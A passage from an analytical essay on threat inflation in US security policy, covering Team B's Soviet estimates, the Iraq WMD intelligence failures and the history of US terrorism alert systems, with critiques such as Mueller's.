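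Small changes in accuracy make a great difference to this argument. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance r, and its misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then the chance that the silo survives is

0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose r is 300 metres and the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. With a CEP of 300 metres, each warhead has an even chance of destroying its silo, and about 250 silos survive. With a CEP of 200 metres, only about 44 do. An analyst who underestimated the CEP by 100 metres could therefore mistake the loss of three-quarters of the force for the loss of nearly all of it. These figures assume that every Soviet missile works and that no American missile is launched before the warheads arrive.

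Team B was right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet missile accuracy in the early 1970s, but it then overestimated the accuracy of the two main Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and the SS-19. The agencies did the same after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, and their estimates overstated the missiles' accuracy from then until 1980. Garthoff attributes the agencies' error to the tests, not to Team B's influence, and notes that nobody recognised the mistake until 1983.

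The agencies changed the predicted date of the danger as their accuracy figures changed. In the estimate for 1973, they expected a high threat to Minuteman by 1982. A year later they said 1981 to 1985, and in 1978 they brought the date forward to 1980 or 1981. After correcting the accuracy figures, they postponed it to the early 1990s.

By then a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, had given a reassuring answer to the argument that did not depend on how accurate Soviet missiles were. Its members still had the old, more alarming estimate when they reported in April 1983, but they pointed out that the United States had bombers and submarines as well as ICBMs precisely so that it could retaliate if an enemy destroyed one of the three. The agencies had made the same point ten years earlier, when they first predicted the threat to Minuteman.

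This depended on the submarines surviving. Team B recognized that, and suspected that the agencies were so dismissive of Soviet submarine detection because dismissing it supported their belief that the Soviet Union could never gain a useful superiority. The suspicion may have been partly right. But because so much depended on the submarines, Team B's case for Soviet superiority relied on a detection system that nobody had seen.

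### A slowdown in Soviet spending

Team B had also attacked the agencies for suggesting that the needs of the civilian economy might limit Soviet forces. It saw no sign of such a limit and thought one unlikely in the foreseeable future. But according to Garthoff, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending, and they did not speed it up again for nine years.

The intelligence agencies also missed the slowdown in Soviet defence spending. For years they estimated that it was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, and officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations used the figure to argue for larger American defence budgets. In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 percent a year, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Over six years, spending that grows by 2 percent a year rises by about 13 percent, compared with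 about 30 percent at a rate of 4.5 percent.

The CIA quietly gave Congress the new figures in 1983. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, stopped mentioning the subject. The correction removed one of the main arguments for spending more each year, though the case for a strong defence remained because the Soviet Union was still spending a great deal.

In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its past forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. It found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise these forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons, the agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated only one. In 1972 they expected a new heavy bomber by 1978, but it arrived in 1988. From 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high.

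A run of errors this long, mostly in one direction, is unlikely to be bad luck. The agencies had some excuse for their errors on warheads, because the United States never ratified the 1979 treaty that would have limited them, and the analysts assumed the limits would not apply. But the pattern also fits the cycle that Tetlock and Mellers describe, in which an agency blamed for missing a danger starts to overestimate it. Garthoff similarly traces the fears of the 1970s partly to the low forecasts of the 1960s.

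### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders start from those low forecasts. In separate remarks attached to the Senate committee's report, Senator Malcolm Wallop recalled that the agencies had first said the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that it would not exceed the American number by much, then that it would not seek decisive superiority. The first two judgments had proved wrong, so Wallop thought it fair to ask whether the third would too. He said officials who disagreed had been "confined to little footnotes".

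Their second example was military spending. A source with access to the Soviet military budget for 1970 had shown that it was twice as large as the agencies believed, and the agencies had since accepted that their estimates had been about half the true figure for a decade or more. They had seriously misjudged the burden on the Soviet economy, but the higher figure did not mean that the Soviets had more missiles than satellites had already counted.

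The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an official reply to Team B, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but finds the central complaint "close to the mark", because the agencies did too little to understand what drove Soviet policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints excerpts from Team B's report, contends that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments, including rivalry between agencies and the habit of judging each weapon programme in isolation.

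Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members, arguing that if the aim was to learn why the agencies had been too optimistic, it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that someone running the same experiment in 1962 would have wanted people who had doubted the missile gap.

Moynihan's comparison is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Team B's admirers drew. Sceptics are well placed to find the weak points in an estimate, and Team B found some, but they are likely to do badly at replacing it, because knowing the direction of an error is little help in deciding how large the correction should be. A team of missile-gap sceptics in 1962 would have explained the overestimates very well, and might then have forecast too few Soviet missiles for 1970.

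### Rival teams in practice

The Senate committee declined to judge whose estimates were right and looked only at how the exercise had worked. It found the two technical teams the most rewarding. They and the agencies' analysts exchanged arguments, and both sides learned something. The team on Soviet objectives had little such exchange with the analysts. The committee thought the choice of that team's members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the team had spent too much time attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

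A good discussion did not guarantee a correct answer. Team B's main report refers readers to the technical team for its views on missile accuracy, which were among those Garthoff later found mistaken. Further tests and better analysis corrected the accuracy estimate within seven years, but no test could settle whether Soviet leaders sought world domination.

Secrecy did further damage. Team B had stated openly that its members were chosen for their views, but the accounts leaked to newspapers were, according to the committee, garbled and one-sided. On 26 December 1976 The New York Times reported a claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. The committee said this was wrong, and Garthoff agrees that the direct effect was small, although some CIA statements about Soviet aims became more cautious. The public effect was probably larger. Moynihan wrote that by early 1978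 the idea that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States had gone "from heresy to respectability".

Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official side already included the armed services, which were free to dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did. Team B therefore mostly strengthened a view that the Air Force had been putting in footnotes for years, rather than supplying a missing one. Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, had briefed the team.

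The senators disagreed about what to do next time. The committee wanted outside panels with a broad range of opinion. Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. His design avoids pushing everyone towards a vague compromise, but it needs at least two advocates. In 1976 there was only one, facing a committee of agencies trying to reach an agreed view. Garthoff thinks the exercise lacked a more imaginative "Team C", which might have asked whether the Soviet Union could keep up its effort at all.

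Moynihan proposed judging such contests by how well each side had predicted and explained recent events. In 1978, he thought this standard favoured Team B because forecasts over the previous decade had been too low. By 1989, however, the CIA's forecasts had been too high for a decade.

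## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 2002–2003

The alarm over Iraq started with a president's policy rather than an armed service seeking more weapons. Kaufmann writes that George W. Bush and his senior officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, since early 2001, and that in the summer of 2002 they began campaigning publicly for a war to remove him. They argued that Saddam was too reckless to deter, worked with the terrorist group al-Qaeda, had chemical and biological weapons, and would soon have nuclear ones. The nuclear claim mattered most, because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 had. American and allied forces invaded in March 2003 and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

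### The programme before 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, international inspectors uncovered a much larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence agencies had known about. The agencies' analysts had good reason to fear a second miss, because they could expect more blame for it than for a false alarm. In 2002 they still cited the 1991 discoveries as proof of how well Iraq could hide things.

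Kaufmann disputes that the earlier estimates were too low. Bush said inspectors had found Iraq "six months away" from a nuclear weapon, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found that Iraq had completed only 8 of the 90 electromagnetic separators for its first enrichment plant, and one of 120 centrifuges for a trial run. Kaufmann thinks Iraq might have had a bomb by 1996. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, recalled that before the 1991 war experts had thought Iraq was at least five to seven years away, and called them "flat wrong". On Kaufmann's figures, their estimate was about right, even though the agencies had missed much of the equipment.

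By November 1992 the IAEA had removed or destroyed the equipment and nuclear material from Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, or confirmed that Iraq had destroyed them, except for some items it recovered later. When it suspended inspections in December 1998, it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of material for a nuclear weapon. For the next four years, intelligence agencies had to work largely without inspectors in Iraq.

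### The aluminium tubes

The best evidence for a revived nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas inside a strong tube, called a rotor, so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so making a bomb takes thousands of them. Most US agencies thought the tubes were meant to be rotors.

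Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has long experience of enriching uranium, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) accepted their view and thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It pointed out that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that didn't fit centrifuges, and was making little effort to hide the purchases. Kaufmann adds that Iraq had stopped using this alloy in centrifuges before 1991 and that the tubes had coatings suitable for rockets. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes. The agencies calculated that 25,000 centrifuges could make enough uranium for about two bombs a year, so the order was nearly five times what such a plant would need.

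### The estimate and its public summary

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the intelligence agencies had never written one devoted to that subject. They finished the new estimate within weeks.

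The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts of the National Intelligence Estimate that the White House released in July 2003. Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, with moderate confidence, that it would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but rejected the main evidence for this, the aluminium tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, rejected both the conclusion and the evidence. It thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but that what the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was making a comprehensive effort to get them.

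The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and also that they were failing to detect parts of its weapons programmes. The second judgment was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it meant that the agencies could not treat finding little evidence as a strong sign that the programmes did not exist. Air Force officers had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles that they expected but could not find.

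The CIA's public report, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), came out in the same month as the secret estimate. The table compares the key judgments of the two documents.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | "Most agencies" think Iraq is rebuilding it; INR dissents at length | "Most analysts" think so; no mention of INR |
| Tubes | Energy and INR think they are probably not for centrifuges | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
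| Limits of the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Iraq "hides large portions" of its efforts |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq appears to be avoiding terrorist attacks for now | No such judgment; biological weapons could "potentially" reach the US homeland |

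The summary's phrase "some believe" was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the doubters included the government's own specialists in enriching uranium. The summary also replaced an admission of ignorance with a statement about Iraqi concealment. The CIA published the summary, so an intelligence agency had dropped many of the qualifications before any politician quoted it.

Kaufmann counts forty caveats or dissents in the estimate that were kept secret until July 2003. Members of Congress could read the full estimate before they voted in October 2002 to authorise the war, so they had less excuse than the public for not knowing about them. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests secret government documents, asked for the estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

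### The speeches

Officials made some of their strongest claims before the estimate existed. On 26 August 2002 Dick Cheney, the vice president, said that many officials were convinced Saddam would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon". On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. The Energy Department's specialists had already concluded nearly the opposite. Rice's claim fails the evidence test, and she could not have been misled by the estimate's summary, because it did not exist yet.

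In January 2003 Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Kaufmann says that Robert Joseph, a member of Rice's staff, had asked the CIA weapons expert Alan Foley to support the story. When Foley said it was not credible, Joseph asked whether the president could attribute it to the British, and Foley eventually agreed that the British had once reported it. Bush's sentence was therefore literally defensible, but listeners would naturally have assumed that US agencies believed the claim.

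The intelligence agencies share the blame for the claim that Iraq sought uranium from Africa. Kaufmann says the CIA had told the White House in early 2002 that the claim was baseless, but the October estimate still included a foreign report that Niger planned to sell uranium to Iraq, and stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy uranium ore. The analysts added that they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any. INR called the claims "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared in an annex sixty pages later.

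Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was more careful about the tubes. In his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he acknowledged that experts disagreed about their purpose, then argued that they were for centrifuges. His own department's intelligence bureau thought they were for something else.

### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had visited 141 sites and found no "plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency considered it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could use the aluminium tubes in centrifuges. It also found that the documents behind the reports of uranium deals between Iraq and Niger were fakes. One was supposedly signed by a minister who had left office eleven years earlier.

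These findings deserved a lot of weight because, as Kaufmann points out, enrichment plants are large and hard to move, so inspectors with free access can largely rule them out. Chemical and biological weapons are much easier to hide. The claim about a nuclear programme was arguable in October but much weaker by March. On 16 March, days before the invasion began, Cheney responded that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, "frankly is wrong", and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq.

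In October 2003 David Kay, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, reported that Saddam had still wanted nuclear weapons but that the search team had found no evidence that Iraq had taken significant steps to build them since 1998. In January 2004 Kay said of the chemical and biological stockpiles, "I don't think they existed."

### Political pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressuring analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed the agencies, concluding that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, also found no case in which pressure had changed a judgment. But the commission thought analysts had worked in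 an environment that did little to encourage doubt about the accepted view.

Kaufmann, writing shortly before the Senate committee reported, had described coercion. Besides the exchange between Joseph and Foley, he reports that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, pressed two FBI agents to admit they could not disprove that a September 11 hijacker had met an Iraqi spy in Prague. Anonymous intelligence officials complained dozens of times that Wolfowitz, Cheney, Rumsfeld and others routinely interfered in analysts' work. Administration officials also publicised stories from Iraqi exiles whom the US government was paying for intelligence and who stood to gain from Saddam's fall, although CIA and Pentagon analysts warned that such sources were unreliable.

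Both accounts could be largely true. Wolfowitz's demand concerned terrorism, and Joseph wanted wording for a speech, so neither episode shows an analyst changing a judgment about weapons. But an analyst who had given way to pressure would be reluctant to admit it, and might not even know. Repeated demands to re-examine the reassuring reports, but not the alarming ones, could bias the conclusions even if no one dictated them.

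Critics also object that neither inquiry examined how politicians used the intelligence. The Silberman–Robb commission had no authority to examine this, and the Senate committee left it to a later report. In that report, published in 2008, the committee's majority found that officials' statements about a nuclear programme had generally matched the intelligence agencies' estimates but had not conveyed the substantial disagreements among the agencies.

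Kaufmann goes too far in writing that the errors "did not result from mistakes" by the agencies. The agencies' high confidence about chemical and biological weapons was wrong, and nobody has shown that politicians dictated it. On the nuclear claim, the agencies judged poorly but recorded the objections, while officials presented the disputed case as settled.

Fear of missing another threat explains the agencies' errors better than money does. During the missile gap, each service's forecast suited its budget, but the CIA had no weapons program to promote in Iraq's case. The dissents came largely from people who knew the equipment: the Energy Department on centrifuges and Air Force intelligence on drones. Fear of a miss can't explain, however, why Rice said the aluminum tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

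### Why public debate failed to correct the claim

In theory, voters in a democracy should catch such exaggerations, because they bear the burden of war and can hear both sides. Many political scientists call this open competition between arguments the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann gives five reasons why it failed in the debate over Iraq.

First, the administration shifted the debate away from containment. Before 2002 most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq, meaning prevent it from attacking its neighbours. Officials left that view uncontested and argued that Saddam might attack Americans directly. Suppose 60 voters in 100 trust containment and 40 want to overthrow Saddam. If 25 of the 60 come to think that a direct attack is the greater worry, 65 will favour war, even if all 60 still believe that containment protects Iraq's neighbours. Kaufmann compares this with the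 realignment of American politics around slavery in the 1850s, which split a Democratic majority that had formed around economic policy.

The administration also controlled which intelligence became public, and a president speaks on foreign policy with an authority that critics can't match. In a December 2002 poll, 52 percent of Americans said they would sooner believe the administration, and 36 percent the inspectors. The press, independent experts and the opposition party should have criticised the administration's claims, but mostly did not. A study of two weeks of television news in early 2003 found that more than half of the 393 sources who spoke about Iraq were US officials and only 4 percent were sceptical Americans. No senator or representative questioned the nuclear claim at congressional hearings from July to October 2002.

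Kaufmann's fifth reason is the shock of September 11, which made people less sceptical of anyone promising to protect them. Ronald Krebs, another political scientist, thinks it mattered far more than the others. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) sets out their competing explanations, and the political scientist Daniel Nexon quotes Krebs at length in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005). Krebs argues that the attacks led Americans to ask what was possible instead of what was probable. Democrats who doubted the case for war kept quiet mainly because they had no reply that frightened voters would accept. He thinks the powers of the presidency played little part.

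Nexon thinks Krebs is right about the psychology but sees a risk of circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure doesn't show that no opposition could have succeeded. Some Democrats may have been frightened themselves.

Kaufmann holds that September 11 helped the administration, but that it is hard to say whether the war would have happened without it. His polling figures are some evidence that the administration's campaign for war mattered too. Support for invading Iraq was as high as 74 percent in November 2001 and fell to about 50 percent by August 2002, as the attacks receded. It then rose to 66 percent by March 2003, while officials were making their case. Krebs could answer that the campaign worked only because the attacks had prepared people to believe it, which a single case can't confirm or rule out.

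How likely this is to happen again depends on which of them is right. If Krebs is right, the danger is greatest after a terrible attack. Kaufmann thinks it is more constant, because his other four causes are part of how American politics works. To reduce it, he proposed fewer political appointees in the intelligence agencies and longer terms for their heads. He feared that the director of national intelligence the Bush administration was then proposing would make the agencies more responsive to political direction. Congress created the post in December 2004.

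## US terrorism alert levels since 2002

The September 11 attacks also led the United States to adopt a public scale of terrorism risk, the Homeland Security Advisory System, which the White House introduced in March 2002. Bush's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) created the system and defined five levels of risk: green (low), blue (general), yellow (significant), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level never fell to blue or green in the nine years the system lasted.

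### Who chose the colour

At first the attorney general set the level, after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3, as amended* later gave the job to the secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Officials had to consider whether any threat information was credible, whether other sources corroborated it, whether the threat was specific or imminent, and how grave the consequences could be.

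Bush specified that the alert level should be set by "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation", and no colour stood for any particular probability. Each colour also combined the probability of an attack with its gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely enormous one. This makes the evidence test hard to apply, because nobody can show that a risk officials called "significant" was smaller than they claimed.

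Bush did not say what would have to change before the level could fall to green. He also wrote in the directive that the country would remain at risk of attack for the foreseeable future, which made it hard for any official to declare the risk low.

### Every change, 2002–2011

The level started at yellow. Officials raised it eight times, five times for the whole country and three times for particular industries.

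| Raised | Days | Applied to | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Sept 2002 | 14 | Whole country | A captured al-Qaeda operative's account of plots timed for the September 11 anniversary |
| 7 Feb 2003 | 20 | Whole country | Reports of plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
| 17 March 2003 | 30 | Whole country | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
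| 21 Dec 2003 | 19 | Whole country | More reports of threats around the holidays |
| 1 Aug 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Specific information about targets |
| 7 July 2005 | 36 | Mass transit | Bombings in London that day |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Over four and a half years | Commercial aviation | A British plot to blow up airliners |

All eight increases in the alert level were to orange, except that flights from Britain went to red for three days in August 2006. The whole country spent 93 days at orange and the rest of the nine years at yellow. The national level did not change after 9 January 2004. It was still yellow in November 2009, when an Army psychiatrist shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas.

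Officials lowered the national level from orange to yellow within about a month each time. In four of the five cases they noted that a risky date had passed, such as the September 11 anniversary, the end of the Hajj pilgrimage or the holidays. The decision was fairly safe for them because yellow still warned of a significant risk, which would have given them some protection from blame if an attack had followed, and more than blue would have.

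Alerts for particular industries lasted longer. Officials ended those for finance and transit because security had improved, not because the danger had passed. Aviation stayed at orange until the government abolished the colour-coded system.

### Approval ratings and the 2004 election

Many people suspected that the Bush administration was using the alerts to win support. Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, tested whether the alerts had that effect. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), he compared the terror alerts that The Washington Post reported between February 2001 and May 2004 with 131 Gallup polls on the president. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning, according to an account quoted by the blog Southerly Buster (2004). Willer found that approval of Bush's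 handling of the economy rose too, which suggests that people were rallying to their leader more than judging his security policy. The evidence on how long the effect lasted was mixed.

Willer controlled for the war in Afghanistan, the start of the Iraq war and the capture of Saddam Hussein, but not for good economic news. These controls matter because warnings often came near major events. The national level rose to orange five times, all during the study period. One rise came three days before the invasion of Iraq and another eight days after Saddam's capture. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from that of the news around it. Other researchers, using national surveys and a series of polls in Michigan, found that orange alerts made people more worried about another attack but had no effect on presidential approval. If Willer's figure is right, it shows that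 a president could gain from a warning, but it doesn't show that anyone issued one for that reason.

Many Democrats were suspicious of the August 2004 alert because it came three days after their party's convention. Within two days, The New York Times reported that much of the information behind it was several years old. Al-Qaeda had apparently scouted the buildings before September 11. Old surveillance can still point to a real threat, since al-Qaeda often planned attacks for years, but the public had heard only that the information was new. Officials lowered the alert level eight days after the election.

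On 29 October 2004, four days before the presidential election, a new video of Osama bin Laden appeared. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, writes in his memoir *The Test of Our Times* (2009) that John Ashcroft, the attorney general, strongly urged raising the alert level and that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, supported him. Ridge's department saw no case for raising it, and the level did not change. Ridge recalls wondering whether the argument was about security or politics.

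Spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld rejected this account. Frances Townsend, the White House adviser who led the discussion, said politics had played no part in it. Ridge then told interviewers that he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of political motives. That leaves a disagreement about how to interpret a video, which the officials more cautious about raising the alert level won. Ashcroft and Rumsfeld could sincerely have thought that a message from bin Laden just before an election signalled an attack.

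Ridge had made a broader and less noticed claim in May 2005, soon after leaving office. He told reporters that his department was usually the least inclined to raise the level, and that others had sometimes pressed for a rise on thin evidence. Ridge had a reputation to protect, but the claim is plausible. DHS might have had the strongest budgetary reason to raise the alarm, since Congress had created it to prevent terrorism. But it also ran the alert system, so it heard the complaints from mayors and police chiefs who had to pay for extra patrols, and it would suffer most if people stopped believing the warnings.

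### Why the colours failed

People stopped believing the alerts. Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007) notes that the federal government cannot order states, cities and companies to protect themselves, so it has to persuade them that precautions are worth the cost. It can do this by sharing its evidence or by earning enough trust that they will take its word. The government did neither with the colour system, and the system offered no way to restore people's confidence as they came to see it as politically manipulated. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists more practical complaints, including vague warnings, a lack of specific advice and the cost of each change in level.

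In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the new secretary, gave a task force 60 days to review the system. In its summary, reproduced by Security Debrief, the members complained that the level "more easily moves up than comes down" and that it was "institutionally difficult" for the department to lower it. They split evenly over whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any heightened alert should end automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Officials would then have to defend extending an alert rather than ending it. The task force also wanted the department to tell the public afterwards what had become of each threat.

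This complaint applies only partly to the national alert level, which officials had lowered from orange five times. It applies much better to aviation, and also to the two colours that officials never used. The task force recommended three levels, with "guarded" as the lowest, because it believed the nation would always be on guard after 2001. Its reform would have made individual alarms easier to end but removed the option of declaring a low risk.

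### Alerts that expire and bulletins that return

In April 2011 DHS replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which has no standing level. It originally had two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat whose time and place are uncertain, and "imminent" for one that is specific and close. Every alert has an expiry date (a "sunset provision" in DHS's *NTAS Frequently Asked Questions*), which the secretary can extend.

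The threshold was so high that DHS issued no alert of either kind for more than four years, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. In December 2015 it added a third type of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that do not justify an alert. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* says the change was not a response to any specific, credible threat. The first bulletin warned of people who turn to terrorism on their own after seeing propaganda online.

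A threat that isn't tied to a particular plot has no natural end, and DHS kept renewing its bulletins. By May 2018 it had reissued the first one six times, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *Reissue of the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) Bulletin* (2018). In January 2020, after the United States killed an Iranian general, DHS issued a bulletin about Iran but acknowledged that it knew of no specific, credible threat at home, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2020), a notice to airport executives. The Virginia Fusion Center (2023), a state office that shares intelligence with police, counted eight bulletins between January 2021 and May 2023, or about one every four months, and the eighth replaced one that was still in force. Including the June 2025 bulletin, these figures add up to at least 17 bulletins since 2015.

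Renewing a bulletin does not by itself show that DHS exaggerated the threat. Most of the trends were real, and the wording could be careful and more informative than a colour-coded alert level. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iran, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) said that low-level cyberattacks by Iran's sympathisers were likely, but said only that violence by extremists would become more likely if Iranian leaders issued a religious ruling calling for it.

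The June 2025 bulletin expired on 22 September, and DHS did not renew it. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, but DHS still issued no bulletin. The security consultant Charles Sowell, in HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), noted that the NTAS website had gone unmanaged since 17 February because of a funding lapse, but thought this a poor excuse. In late April, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that DHS had issued no bulletin in nearly a year, although there had been at least four extremist attacks in the United States since the war began.

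The White House also held back a joint bulletin from DHS, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center that was meant to warn police of Iran-related threats (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026, *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*). An official said the draft was badly written and needed checking for accuracy. That may be true, but a president who has just started a war also has reason not to publicize the danger of retaliation at home.

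A separate dispute concerned an FBI notice to Californian police, which reported that Iran had "allegedly aspired" to launch drones at the state from a ship if the United States attacked. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, replied that no such threat from Iran to the homeland existed "and it never did", according to The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). The FBI's information was weak, so Leavitt could reasonably have called it unconfirmed, but ruling out the threat needed much stronger evidence than the White House offered. The government still issued some warnings. In September, before the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, ABC30's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary warns foreign terrorist groups continue* (2026) described a federal bulletin, reviewed by ABC News, in which officials said that foreign groups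 were still encouraging attacks.

### Was the danger overstated?

The best-known argument that the terrorist threat was inflated comes from John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University. In *Overblown* (2006), Mueller points out that international terrorists had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s, including on September 11, as had lightning, collisions with deer, or peanut allergies. Mueller thinks the reaction to terrorism often does more harm than terrorism itself, and cites an estimate that more than 1,000 people died on the roads in late 2001 because they were afraid to fly.

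Mueller also collected official claims that later looked wrong. In 2002 intelligence officials estimated that there were 2,000 to 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Three years later the FBI conceded in a secret report that it had not found any true al-Qaeda cells in the country. Its director, Robert Mueller (no relation), told the Senate that he was very concerned about "what we are not seeing". The FBI might have missed a few cells, but thousands of trained operatives would have been very hard to miss.

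With the engineer Mark Stewart, Mueller later asked whether the extra security was worth its price. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimate that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. They assume that this extra spending prevented 45 percent of the losses that terrorists would otherwise have caused, which they consider generous. If a typical attack costs $100 million, roughly what they think the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have done, the number of attacks needed each year to justify the spending is

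$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667

That is more than four a day. The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each attack cost $200 billion, which is within the range of estimates for September 11, the spending would pay for itself if one would otherwise happen about every 14 months. For a nuclear explosion in a city that cost $5 trillion, a chance of about 3 percent a year would be enough.

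Mueller's critics therefore object most strongly to his use of averages. Someone who had averaged American deaths from terrorism up to 2000 would not have foreseen an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard fitted statistical models to the worldwide record of terrorist attacks, in which most attacks kill few people and a handful kill many. They estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 in the four decades after 1968. On that estimate the attack was unusual, but likely enough that analysts should include such attacks in their forecasts.

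Mueller accepts that a nuclear attack would change the calculation, but thinks one is extremely unlikely. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists twenty obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to build and explode a bomb. With an even chance at each, they would succeed about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). This calculation treats the obstacles as independent, but a group skilled enough to clear the first ten would probably have better than even odds on the rest. It could also try again after some failures. With an 80 percent chance at each obstacle, the group would succeed about once in 87 attempts. Mueller is probably right that the danger is small, but his estimate of it is unreliable.

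Defenders of the official view also point to plots that never became attacks. The men arrested in Britain in August 2006 planned to smuggle liquid explosives onto at least seven airliners and could have killed well over a thousand people. American police have since disrupted several potentially lethal plots backed by Iran, according to the DHS bulletin of June 2025. These cases are good evidence that some terrorists are serious and capable, but weaker evidence for the alert system, since the British police had arrested the suspects before the United States raised the level to red. Mueller, who has studied dozens of foiled plots against American targets, thinks most of the plotters were too inept to do much damage.

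The argument that losses were low because protection worked is harder to answer. Mueller replies that the United States is full of shopping centres, stations and crowds that no one could guard. If many capable terrorists had been in the country and security had merely kept them away from airports, they would probably have attacked those places instead. This counts against the value of guards and barriers, but much less against surveillance and arrests, which protect every target at once, or against the war in Afghanistan, which deprived al-Qaeda of its bases. The decade would probably have been quiet whether the danger had been small all along or the government had dealt with a large one.

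The threat has also changed since Mueller wrote. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a mixture of organised groups, loose networks and individuals, with no single dominant enemy. It warns that several groups in Africa are growing stronger, and that those that do not now intend to attack the United States could change their minds.

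## Claims that the United States is losing an AI race with China

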